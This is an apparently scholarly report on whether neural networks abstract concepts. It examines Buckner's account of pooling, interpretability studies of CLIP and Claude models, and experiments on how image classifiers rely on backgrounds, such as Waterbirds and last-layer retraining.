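A footnote in the survey limits the argument. Convolutional networks have an advantage only with nuisances that form a mathematical group. Roughly, this means that two changes made in succession amount to a third of the same kind, and that any change can be undone. Shifts and rotations meet both conditions. But when a fence hides half of a cow, no shift or rotation will bring the hidden half back. Convolutional networks are no more efficient than other designs at handling such occlusions, or changes of lighting.

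Replacing the pasture behind a cow with a beach is not a shift or a rotation, and Buckner's lists of common nuisances do not include backgrounds. Pooling also works the same way on every feature, so a filter for grass texture, like one for horns, becomes a detector that responds to its feature anywhere in the picture. Whether the network relies on the grass detector when it labels an image "cow" depends on its training. The survey does say that sparse connections, together with training methods that discourage a network from memorising its examples, favour features that don't depend on subtle details of the context, but a whole field of grass is not a subtle detail. The mechanism therefore explains well how a network can generalise over the position and pose of an instance, but explains much less well how it could ignore the background.

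Networks' tolerance for variation has gaps even for a single object. In an *adversarial example*, a small amount of carefully chosen noise is added to a picture, and a network that had labeled it correctly with high confidence now gives it a wrong label with high confidence, although people can barely see a difference. The same altered pictures often fool networks with other designs and other training data. Buckner replies that such pictures hardly occur in nature, and that he wants to explain how mammals and networks tell categories apart in natural conditions. That limit is reasonable for a theory of perception but less reasonable for the question of abstraction, because a network that had kept only what makes a cow a cow should still recognize the cow after a change that leaves it looking the same.

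Another objection is that engineers do the abstracting for the network. In a debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that LeCun's networks had translational invariance built in rather than learned from experience. Brooks's complaint then seems to apply again, because engineers decided beforehand that position should not matter.

Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, answers that an empiricist can accept built-in machinery as long as it is general. He replaces Hume's principle that simple ideas are copies of sense impressions with a *Transformation Principle*, according to which the mind derives its simple concepts from sense impressions through systematic transformations that are not specific to any one subject. A bias towards ignoring position applies equally to chairs, spoken words and Go boards, and contains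 no information about what a chair is. This seems right about chairs, but it means that some of a trained network's tolerance to variation is there before training. A fair test of what the network has learned therefore has to use a kind of variation that the design doesn't already cover.

Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, object that the book states its general theory of the mind too vaguely to yield predictions. That theory holds that several general-purpose faculties, such as memory, imagination and attention, together produce rational thought. The objection is weaker against the book's narrower account of abstraction, since anyone can choose a nuisance variable and measure how much a layer's activity changes with it.

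### From the category back to an example

Buckner thinks that the same machinery can settle the dispute between Locke and Hume. Locke never explained how the mind knows what to leave out, and Hume attributed our ability to pick suitable examples to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". In Buckner's view, the two problems concern opposite directions of the same process, which goes from examples to the category and from the category back to examples.

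As information moves up through a network's layers, pooling leaves out particular details, which is how Locke described abstraction. According to the survey, max-pooling makes the exact position or pose of a feature irrelevant to the category, without anyone having to define the category first. The general idea is then a region rather than an image. Buckner suggests that the closest thing to a picture of it may be a work like Picasso's *L'Aficionado*, a jumble of bullfighting motifs that doesn't resemble any particular fan.

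On the way down, the network would run its transformations in reverse. If it keeps a particular chair's point within the region for chairs, it could in principle restore that chair's size, angle and position. It could also start from a new point and produce a chair that nobody has seen. Buckner cites a network that generates pictures of chairs from many angles, and of chairs intermediate between two given ones.

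Pooling makes it difficult to get back to the original image. A maximum of 0.9 could have come from any of the three positions, so there are three possible pictures. Simple attempts to reverse the process leave a checkerboard pattern in the image. Engineers have reduced the problem by adding assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels usually have similar contrast, or by training extra layers to fill in plausible details. These additions weaken the claim that the network uses the same machinery in both directions, because part of what it needs to go back comes from outside that machinery.

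However, a network loses less information through its layers than the example suggests. Buckner reports an analysis by Hong and colleagues (2016), who found that information about nuisance variables was most accessible in the deepest layers of networks trained to recognise objects. Overlapping pooling groups help show how this is possible. If one group covers positions 1 to 3 and another covers positions 2 to 4, an edge at position 1 gives maxima of 0.9 and 0, while an edge at position 2 gives 0.9 and 0.9. Each maximum discards the edge's position within its group, but the two maxima together still distinguish the pictures.

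This supports Buckner's appeal to Hume but weakens his appeal to Locke. If the deepest layers still contain a chair's position and size, the network hasn't subtracted them. Locke's account then survives only if abstraction is read as selective attention. Buckner's definition fits that reading well, because it requires tolerance but not deletion.

*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on Buckner's book, disputes the part about Hume. It draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's demand that Hume explain how past associations affect present thoughts. When someone has learned to associate a bell with food, the idea of the bell has to bring the idea of food to mind. The commentary rightly distinguishes this from what an image-generating network can do, which is to turn a general representation of bells into an image of some bell. But the objection doesn't affect Hume's account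 of general ideas, in which the word "bell" has to bring suitable bells to mind. Generative networks partly explain how that could happen, since they can produce varied examples of a category without storing each one.

### Networks without pooling

Transformers, which engineers now use for images as well as text, have no pooling step between their layers. Some convolutional networks also work well without max-pooling, and Buckner allows for this. He holds that a system must aggregate over variants of a feature somehow, and that max-pooling is one of several ways to do it. So his argument applies to transformers only if they aggregate in another way.

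The candidate is *attention*, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text or image. In the description in Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformers*, each element contributes to the output in proportion to its attention weight, and different attention heads can capture different kinds of relationship. In symbols, the output is

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

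where each *v* is the information from one position and the weights *a* add up to 1. The network computes the weights afresh for every input.

Applied to the two edge outputs, (0, 0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0), this gives 0.3 in both cases if all three weights are equal, which is average pooling. If each weight grows steeply with the value at its position, say in proportion to *e*¹⁰ᵛ, nearly all the weight falls on the edge, and the result is 0.8998 in both cases, close to the maximum. But if the head always puts its full weight on the first position, the result is 0 for one picture and 0.9 for the other, so the network has gained no tolerance.

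Attention can therefore perform pooling, but nothing in its design makes it do so. Buckner's book reproduces a table by Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio that matches network designs with the regularities they build in. For attention, the regularity is equivariance over permutations, meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. The edge filter was also equivariant before pooling, when its response still moved with the edge. Attention can also do the opposite of abstraction, by adding information about the beach to the representation of the cow.

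Buckner discusses transformers in the book's chapter on attention, not in the one on perception and Locke. A more relevant note in the first chapter quotes an analysis by Olsson and colleagues (2022) of *induction heads*, which continue a pattern by copying. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Similar heads also work when the second A only resembles the first. For example, if a text has mentioned "two cats" and later continues in French with "deux", such a head could help to predict "chats". Olsson and colleagues suggest that the head may still be doing simple copying, on representations in which earlier layers have already put the English and French versions of a word in the same place.

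If this account is right, a transformer can generalise with very simple machinery, and the abstraction happens in whatever gives "two" and "deux" similar representations. No shift or rotation turns one word into the other, so the similarity has to come from training rather than from a built-in tolerance like that of a convolutional network. Showing that the similarity exists requires looking inside trained models.

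### One neuron for a photograph, a drawing and a word

An early example came from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) described a neuron in one of CLIP's last layers that responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. The paper compared this neuron with neurons that researchers had found in human patients, such as one that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

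This response involves more than ignoring differences such as size or angle, because a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider" have no shape in common. People use both to represent spiders, and the captions contain that information. The same fact makes it doubtful that the neuron stands for one concept. Spiders and Spider-Man share a theme, but a network with a concept of spiders should be able to tell that only some of these pictures contain a spider.

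Goh and colleagues also stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with great confidence. The result shows that written words and visible objects influence the same answer, and that the network failed to separate the apple from the label. A representation that is general across words and objects can therefore make a network's answers depend more on context.

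General features for single things also don't guarantee that a network can track how those things are related. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* collects tests of this on CLIP and similar models. Lewis and colleagues tested a pretrained CLIP model on simple coloured shapes. Its accuracy was above 92% for single combinations such as "red cube". It fell to 31.4% on new combinations with two objects, as in "red cube and blue sphere", and to zero for relations such as "cube behind cylinder". If the features for *red*, *blue*, *cube* and *sphere* are each tolerant of position, the representation can be the same for a red cube with a blue sphere as for a blue cube with a red sphere. The network then can't tell which colour belongs to which shape, which the task requires.

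The commentary also reports a test by Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) that comes close to measuring an abstraction score. The test checks whether CLIP represents *on* and *under* independently of the objects involved. If it does, taking its vector for a mug on a table, subtracting the one for a mug under a table, and adding the one for a bowl under a table should give something close to the vector for a bowl on a table. It rarely did. These results come from models of the early 2020s and are little evidence of what image models can do now. They show that one network can have quite general features for objects but no general feature for a spatial relation, so whether networks abstract has to be assessed separately for each kind of concept.

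### One feature for a bridge in many languages

Later work moved from single neurons to features found by sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) applied these autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and to photographs of the bridge.

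The response to photographs is especially informative because the researchers had trained the autoencoder on text alone, so it could not have learned to match a picture with a phrase. The model itself must have given the photograph and the phrase activation vectors with a common direction. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so the direction also affected what the model wrote.

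The evidence is strongest for high activations. Passages that activated the feature strongly were nearly all about the bridge, but the feature also activated more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. It could be described as a precise detector with some noise, or as a measure of how closely a text is connected with famous sights in and around San Francisco. We can't choose between these descriptions by looking only at the most active examples.

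Looking at the texts that activate a feature also can't show which texts should have activated it but didn't. Finding those requires collecting mentions of the bridge independently and counting how many the feature misses. The feature may miss a mention because the model represents the bridge differently there, or because the autoencoder has divided the concept among several features. The autoencoder can also miss whole concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The absence of a general feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a general representation.

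### The opposite of small in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) looked beyond single features to the steps by which a model reaches an answer. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, each version asking for the opposite of "small" ("big" or "large", *grand* and 大). They traced which features contributed to each answer, using a more readable substitute for part of the network's computation.

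The three traces had much in common. In all three languages, features for smallness and features for opposites together activated features for largeness. Features that depended on the prompt's language then helped turn largeness into a French, Chinese or English word.

To test this description, the researchers changed the features inside the model:

- They suppressed the features for opposites and put in features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a word for something small, in the language of the prompt.
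- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot". The model answered with the word for "cold" in each language.
- They replaced the features for the language of the prompt, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

The substitution of synonyms for opposites is the most informative of these tests. Features from an English prompt should have had little effect on the French and Chinese prompts if those prompts used a separate mechanism for opposites. The result directly supports shared representations of the relation, the word and the answer, and shows that the model uses them. But the experiment covered only one simple task on common words. The researchers also estimated that their tracing method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a few clear cases don't establish how often the model works this way.

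They took a broader measure as well. They gave the model paragraphs on many subjects, with translations, and recorded the set of features that became active anywhere in each version. If *A* is the set for the English version and *B* the set for the French one, the overlap is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For example, if each version activated 100 features and they shared 50, the overlap would be 50 out of 150, or one third. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages provided a baseline, which is necessary because some features are active in almost any text.

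The overlap was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. This makes sense, since the first layers receive words of a particular language and the last layers have to produce them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more than twice the proportion of features in common between languages as a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for pairs such as English and Chinese, which use different scripts. A comparison of only two models can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences in training. Still, the result counts against the suspicion that the overlap comes only from similar spelling.

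This count has weaknesses that the antonym experiment avoids. It includes a feature whether it is strongly or barely active, and it doesn't require the feature to respond to the same sentence in both versions. Two translations of a paragraph about volcanoes could both activate a general feature for geology even if the model represented each sentence quite differently across the two. The count also doesn't show that any of the shared features affect what the model writes.

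The sharing isn't symmetrical between languages. In the antonym task, the shared features for largeness had a stronger direct effect on the English answer, whereas the French and Chinese answers depended more on additional language-specific features. English seems to be the default output language. The model answered in the language of the prompt, so information about the language must have reached the last layers alongside the shared features for meaning.

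## The case that networks mix the object with its background

Pooling works on grass as well as on cows, so if most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a network can raise its accuracy by using both. Researchers have tested how far networks do this by cutting out objects, swapping backgrounds and comparing networks with brains. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

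- *Presence*: the representation contains information about the background.
- *Reliance*: the output depends on the background, so changing the background can change the answer.
- *Inseparability*: nobody can read the object from the representation without help from the background.

A network can represent the background and still keep it separable from the object. How much the network relies on the background depends on the weight its output gives to each. The network would lack a usable representation of the object apart from its usual surroundings only if the two were inseparable.

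### How a classifier can score 95% from the background

Suppose 100 training pictures show equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and 95 of the birds are on their usual background, land or water. A classifier that uses only the background labels 95% of these pictures correctly. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a test where half the birds are on the wrong background, and to 0% on a test where all the birds are on the wrong background.

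A second classifier also reads the bird itself, and this clue is right 90% of the time. If the two clues go wrong independently, the best way to combine them is to add their log odds, counting evidence for a waterbird as positive and evidence for a landbird as negative:

score = ± ln(0.90 / 0.10) ± ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ ± 2.2 ± 2.9

When the clues conflict, the background always wins, because 2.9 is more than 2.2.

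| What the classifier uses | Pictures like the training set | Balanced test | All backgrounds mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Bird only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both, weighted for the training set | 95% | 50% | 0% |

The scores don't distinguish the classifier that uses both clues from the one that ignores the bird. But the first gets 90% on every test once the weight of its background clue is set to zero. A score of 0% on mismatched pictures is therefore strong evidence that a classifier relies on the background, but no evidence that it can't separate the bird from the background. The score also needn't reflect a fault in training, since the background is the better clue in these 100 pictures.

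### Networks trained and tested on backgrounds

*Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2017) tested whether a network could learn to name objects it never saw. The researchers blacked out the rectangle around each object in images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on what remained. It named the missing object correctly 14.41% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The researchers also merged the categories into 127 broader ones and gave the same task to people who knew the categories. The network scored 41.65% on backgrounds alone, and the people scored 18.36%. The people did better on objects alone, scoring 81.25% to the network's 75.32%.

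This shows that photographs contain usable clues outside the object, but not how much an ordinary network uses them. When Zhu and colleagues trained AlexNet on whole photographs, it scored 58.19% on whole photographs, 50.73% on cropped objects and only 3.83% on the blacked-out backgrounds. The background scores are hard to interpret because the black rectangles may have confused the ordinary network, which had never seen any. They may also have helped the network trained on them, since a rectangle's size and shape give clues about the missing object. The score on cropped objects is more informative. The network kept most of its accuracy without most of the background, so inseparability is false for most of the objects it could recognise.

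A network that Zhu and colleagues trained only on cropped objects scored 60.82% on such crops but 33.42% on whole photographs. It had little chance during training to learn which backgrounds go with which objects, such as grass with cows. Part of the drop may come from the objects being smaller in whole photographs, but the result shows that backgrounds can lower accuracy even when a network doesn't rely on them, by adding material it hasn't learned to ignore.

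Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, designed a comparison that measures reliance more directly. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, with 450 test pictures in each. Then they cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy mostly reflects what the background suggests:

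background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random backgrounds

For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the gap was 14.3 percentage points (89.9 − 75.6) after training on the nine classes. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points (82.3 − 76.3). Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer categories nor more training pictures explained much of the improvement.

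The gap in accuracy is good evidence that the networks rely on backgrounds. But both networks still recognised about three quarters of the objects on random backgrounds, where guessing would give 11%, and this is evidence that they can separate an object from its background.

In the same experiments, Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is the worst case among many backgrounds, so it gives little evidence of how often a network would fail in ordinary use. They also concluded that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the test pictures, meaning that it was right on the original picture and wrong when the object was on a random background. But a random background removes helpful clues and also adds misleading ones, so the network might have recognised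 some of those objects with no background at all.

Training can reduce a network's reliance on backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on those kinds of pictures rose by 17.3 percentage points. It scored about 15% on backgrounds alone, little better than guessing. It also became less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background helps identify the object.

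In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet pictures and found that stronger networks got more information from the background. With a white patch over the object, ResNet-18, a small network, named the hidden object 0.89% of the time, while one of the strongest networks, trained on far more images, named it 5.88% of the time. But the stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture. Xiao and colleagues found the same two trends.

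The trends are compatible because the tests measure different things. Covering the object tests how well a network can use the background when it has little other information, while switching the background tests how much the background affects the network's answer when the object is visible. A better network may represent both the object and the background in more detail and still give the background less weight when the object is clearly visible.

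The drop in accuracy also depends on what replaces the original background. On a second set of photographs, VOC12, Sehwag and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white backgrounds and to 46% on textured ones. Both replacements remove the usual surroundings, so the extra loss must come from the texture. A large drop after a switch therefore partly reflects interference from the new background, as it did for the network that Zhu and colleagues had trained on cropped objects.

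All these percentages are for networks from 2020 or earlier, but background reliance also appears in more recent results. In the 2026 experiments by Bersch and colleagues, classifiers still lost accuracy when they were given only the object. Models also predicted the missing object from empty scenes more often than any network in the table that Sehwag and colleagues published. This isn't evidence that background reliance has risen, because one team filled the holes with plausible scenery and the other with white patches. Xiao and colleagues had deliberately avoided trained image-filling tools, since such a tool might learn to repair a damaged flower by adding an insect. Recent systems can also be quite robust, as the 2025 seal detector was when it rarely missed a seal in foreign surroundings. These results come from classifiers and a detector, so they don't establish how much the large vision-language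 models that answer questions about pictures rely on the background.

### Comparisons with the human brain

Some neuroscientists have argued that networks differ from people in mixing the object with its background. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, chose six animals and the scene in which each usually appears, such as polar bears and ice, or gorillas and jungle. They scanned the brains of 19 people who were shown pictures of the animals on neutral backgrounds and separate pictures of the scenes. They gave the same pictures to four convolutional networks. For each brain region and each network layer, they measured how similar the responses to every pair of pictures were, and compared the results with predicted patterns. In one pattern, the responses to different animals are similar to each other, and so are the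 responses to different scenes. In another, the response to each animal is similar to the response to its own scene.

The division into animals and scenes best fitted responses in the regions of visual cortex that respond to objects. The pairing of each animal with its scene appeared only weakly, and only in frontal and parietal regions. The networks also separated animals from scenes in their middle layers, but their last layers placed the polar bear close to the ice. An earlier version of the study, *Object-scene conceptual regularities reveal fundamental differences between biological and artificial object vision* (Bracci, Mraz and colleagues, 2021), described the networks as having "a single entangled representation". The published version more cautiously calls the last layers more entangled than visual cortex, and it puts more stress on what networks and brains have in common.

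The pairing came from the training pictures. Bracci and colleagues trained AlexNet on sets in which they controlled how often each kind of object appeared on its own kind of background. When the background was unrelated to the object, the correlation with the pairing pattern was 0.01. It rose to 0.20, 0.27 and 0.32 as co-occurrence rose to 58%, 83% and 100%.

However, they use "entangled" in a different sense from this report. The polar bear in the test picture had no ice around it, so the resemblance between its representation and the one for ice shows an association between two concepts. A separable code could contain that association too. For example, if one number stood for *bear* and another for *arctic*, a bear on a grey background might raise both, and an empty ice field only the second. To show entanglement in this report's sense, the researchers would have had to move the bear from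 ice to a beach and find that the network coded *bear* differently. They also didn't test whether the association affects the network's answers. It may well be useful knowledge, because the similarities in the networks' last layers agreed quite well with people's judgements of which animals and scenes go together.

Even the association between an object and its usual scene doesn't appear in every test. *Contextual Information Representation of Objects-Scenes in Deep CNNs* (Ohlan, Leeds and Aminoff, 2024) compared objects on white backgrounds with scenes without those objects, in 50 settings such as living rooms. In ResNets trained to label scenes, the top layer represented an object as more similar to its usual scene than to other scenes. ResNets trained on ImageNet did not show this effect, although Bracci and colleagues had found it in one. The two teams used different pictures and different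 measures. Ohlan and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs often show too little of the surroundings for a network to connect an object with a whole scene. This would explain their own result better than it explains why Bracci and colleagues found the effect.

Other recordings suggest that the human brain responds strongly to backgrounds as well. Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual cortex and DCNNs care about object background*, showed 62 people the same objects with no background or with scrambled backgrounds of varying complexity, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The activity differed between pictures with and without a background after about 87 milliseconds. It differed between object categories only after about 110 milliseconds, and much more weakly. Four networks showed a similar order, with early layers reflecting the background and later layers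 the category. In AlexNet, the shallowest of the four, even the output layer grouped pictures by background.

Loke and colleagues also tested the networks with random weights, before any training. The difference between pictures with and without a background lasted almost to the last layer in these networks, whereas in most of the trained networks it gave way to differences in category. Training therefore reduced the influence of the background in a way that the design alone did not. The trained networks may still have encoded the background, because a property can contribute little to the overall similarity between vectors and still be easy for a probe to read, as the position and size of objects are in the deepest layers of some networks.

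The two brain studies are compatible. Scrambled backgrounds have no meaning, so a response to them shows that visual cortex registers that something surrounds the object. It can do so without representing polar bears as similar to ice.

### Depth and legitimate evidence

Results from the shallow AlexNet may not apply to networks in general. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues, 2020) compared networks from one family, with 6 to 152 layers. The researchers pasted objects from 27 categories, such as pianos and speedboats, onto white backgrounds, suitable scenes and unsuitable ones. All the networks did worse on unsuitable scenes than on suitable ones, but the difference shrank with depth. The 6-layer network did better with suitable scenes than with white backgrounds, so it was using the scene as a clue.

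In a second experiment, Seijdel and colleagues trained some networks on objects cut out from their backgrounds and others on whole pictures. Networks with 6 and 10 layers learned faster from the cut-outs. Networks with 18 and 34 layers gained only a small advantage at the start, which soon disappeared. The researchers conclude that deeper networks learn to pick out the object's features without a separate step for finding its outline. The results support the claim that deeper networks rely less on the background, but they don't show whether these networks discard it or represent it in a form that doesn't affect the output.

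People who saw each picture for only 32 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled image, behaved much like the networks. The 38 participants in the analysis did best with white backgrounds, next best with suitable scenes and worst with unsuitable ones. If people have concepts of these objects, then relying on the background does not by itself show that a system lacks them.

A background can be good evidence. In the example with 100 birds, a person sorting more pictures of the same kind would be wise to look at the water, which gives the right answer more often than the bird does. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues note that the background may be necessary for recognizing blurred or distorted objects. Using the background becomes a mistake only when the correlation no longer holds, for instance after someone moves a camera trap from a forest to a desert, and a network couldn't predict that change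 from the original pictures.

People also use scenes for more than identifying objects. *Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex* concludes that people represent the relation between an object and its scene in enough detail to predict how the object will look from a new viewpoint. A system needs information about both the object and the scene to do this, and must keep track of which is which. A network that had filtered out all background information therefore couldn't make this prediction.

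### Retraining the last layer

The most direct test of whether object and background are inseparable keeps the representation fixed and changes only how the network uses it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022) used Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting landbirds and waterbirds onto land and water backgrounds. The set resembles the example with 100 pictures, since 4,555 of its 4,795 training pictures (95%) show a bird on its usual background. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of the set with different proportions of usual backgrounds, then tested each network on birds in scenes and on the same kind of birds on plain grey. In each case they reported accuracy for the worst group, which in the scenes is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

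| Training pictures | Worst group, birds in scenes | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The stronger the correlation in training, the worse the networks did on unusual combinations of bird and background. All of them recognised the birds about equally well on grey. Even the network that had never seen a landbird on water during this training represented landbirds well, but the background outweighed that representation. In the last row, the network trained on grey pictures did about as badly on unusual combinations as the network trained on the 95% set. It had no shortcut to learn from grey pictures, so this again shows interference.

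Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the network's last layer, which turns the final representation into an answer, with one trained on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations. They left the rest of the network unchanged. In their main test on the 95% set, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Retraining the layer had roughly the same effect as setting the background's weight to zero in the example. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the new layer relied less on the background, which is usually a correct clue.

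One objection is that the networks might owe their representation of birds to earlier training on ImageNet, where backgrounds are more varied. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks with no earlier training. They put an easy picture above a harder one, for example a handwritten 0 or 1 above a coat or a dress, and always paired the same digit with the same garment in training. The network used only the digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst combinations. But a new classifier trained on its last representation could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. Retraining the last layer also helped language models that judge two sentences to be contradictory because one contains a word such as "never". It raised accuracy on the worst group of sentence pairs from 65.9% to 74.7%.

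Retraining the last layer can't always recover the object. When the harder pictures showed cars and trucks and the correlation with the digits was perfect, a new classifier could not tell them apart reliably. The network seems not to have learned this distinction properly, which is a failure to represent the object rather than a mixture of object and background. The last layer also isn't responsible for every bias. ResNet-50 followed an object's shape in only 21.4% of pictures where shape and texture conflicted. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

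In Waterbirds and similar cases, then, the object can be separated from its background, but the representation may still be entangled. In the toy table of cows and horses, the column with context mixed in gave (5, 2) and (3, 1) for cows and (1, 2) and (3, 5) for horses. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 3 and 2 for the cows but −1 and −2 for the horses, so a readout trained on both backgrounds classifies every example correctly. A readout trained only on grass would fail on the beach, and the successful retraining used examples of every combination of object and background. A stricter test is cross-condition generalisation, which applies the probe to new contexts without further training.

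Kirichenko and colleagues offer some evidence that goes further. They found that the score a network gave to a bird in a scene was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the scene alone:

score(bird in scene) ≈ score(bird) + score(scene)

If this holds, the bird contributes the same amount on land and on water, as one would expect from a separable representation. But this result concerns only the final scores for two classes, and different arrangements in earlier layers could produce the same sums.

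### Two networks that draw the same skull

All the tests so far measure what a network's representation contains or how its answers change. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can do well on such tests and still be badly organised inside. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting apples and another for counting bricks. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the leaves behind the person. The opposite, a *unified factored representation*, has one mechanism for each concept and keeps different concepts separate.

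The evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting each internal neuron's output across the pixels gives an image for that neuron, and together these images show the network's entire internal behaviour.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures generated by neural networks. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, while a program made small random changes to the networks and let them grow. One line of descent led to a symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layout and random weights, and trained it to reproduce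 the skull using gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. The two pictures look the same.

The two networks differ greatly inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and there are separate neurons for the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two halves match only in the final picture. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole picture and usually broke its symmetry. The published examples are a selection, but the researchers say these are representative and have released the full set.

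A network may represent the mouth as a direction across many neurons, so examining single neurons could miss it. Kumar and colleagues address this objection by looking for the directions in which the activity varies most, and by changing the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. They found similar contrasts in two other Picbreeder pictures and with a more common type of neuron, so the result seems solid within this small setting.

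It is much less certain whether the finding generalises. The trained network saw every pixel of the only picture it would ever have to draw, so learning that the left half predicts the right half would not have improved its output. Such regularities do help a classifier that has to recognise cows in new pictures. The bred network was also unusual because, for many generations, people chose networks whose variations were interesting to look at. Lines in which a small change ruined the picture probably died out, so the network's orderly responses to changed weights may be a direct result of that selection. This supports Kumar and colleagues' view that the search method matters, but it makes the bred skull a demanding standard for networks trained in the usual way. They present their work as a position paper on a toy case and don't claim to have shown that large models have the same problem.

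Kumar and colleagues' first example from a large model is weak. In all three trials of each sum, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten instead of nine as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They infer that it used different algorithms for stationery and animals, but a single algorithm that is sensitive to its input could make the same mistakes. They add that newer models may stop showing such errors while remaining fractured inside. The skull shows that a network can be fractured without making visible errors, so good performance can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside large models. The experiment with the opposite of "small", in which features from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese, is slight evidence against fracture in one such model.

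Later work is mixed. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers by standard methods on artificial sequences generated by several independent processes. A network could represent every combination of the processes' states jointly or represent each process separately. In one case the joint form needed 242 dimensions and the separate form only 10, which would fit five processes with three states each (3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10). The transformers learned the separate form, so gradient descent doesn't always lead to entanglement. But these sequences had clean, independent parts, which photographs and ordinary texts mostly lack. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis and proposes an extra training objective that rewards regular patterns like those in Picbreeder networks. It assumes that such regularity is important, so it doesn't provide independent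 evidence that it is.

The skull and the Waterbirds results are compatible, because the first concerns how a network computes a representation and the second concerns what can be read from its last layer. A network could use one mechanism to detect a duck on water and another to detect a duck on land, and pass both results to the same direction in its last layer. A probe would then find one representation of ducks that works on both backgrounds, even though the computation behind it was fractured. So a disordered response to changed weights doesn't show that the object is unreadable. Kumar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that networks reuse what they learn about a concept as widely as they could, but they haven't shown that networks fail to separate an object from its background.

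## The case that abstraction means separating context, not discarding it

After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of their network on every combination of bird and background, that layer mostly ignored the background, although its input still contained information about it. If abstraction means filtering out context, that input representation is only partly abstract. But under a definition some neuroscientists use, a network can represent the background in full detail and still have a perfectly abstract representation of the bird.

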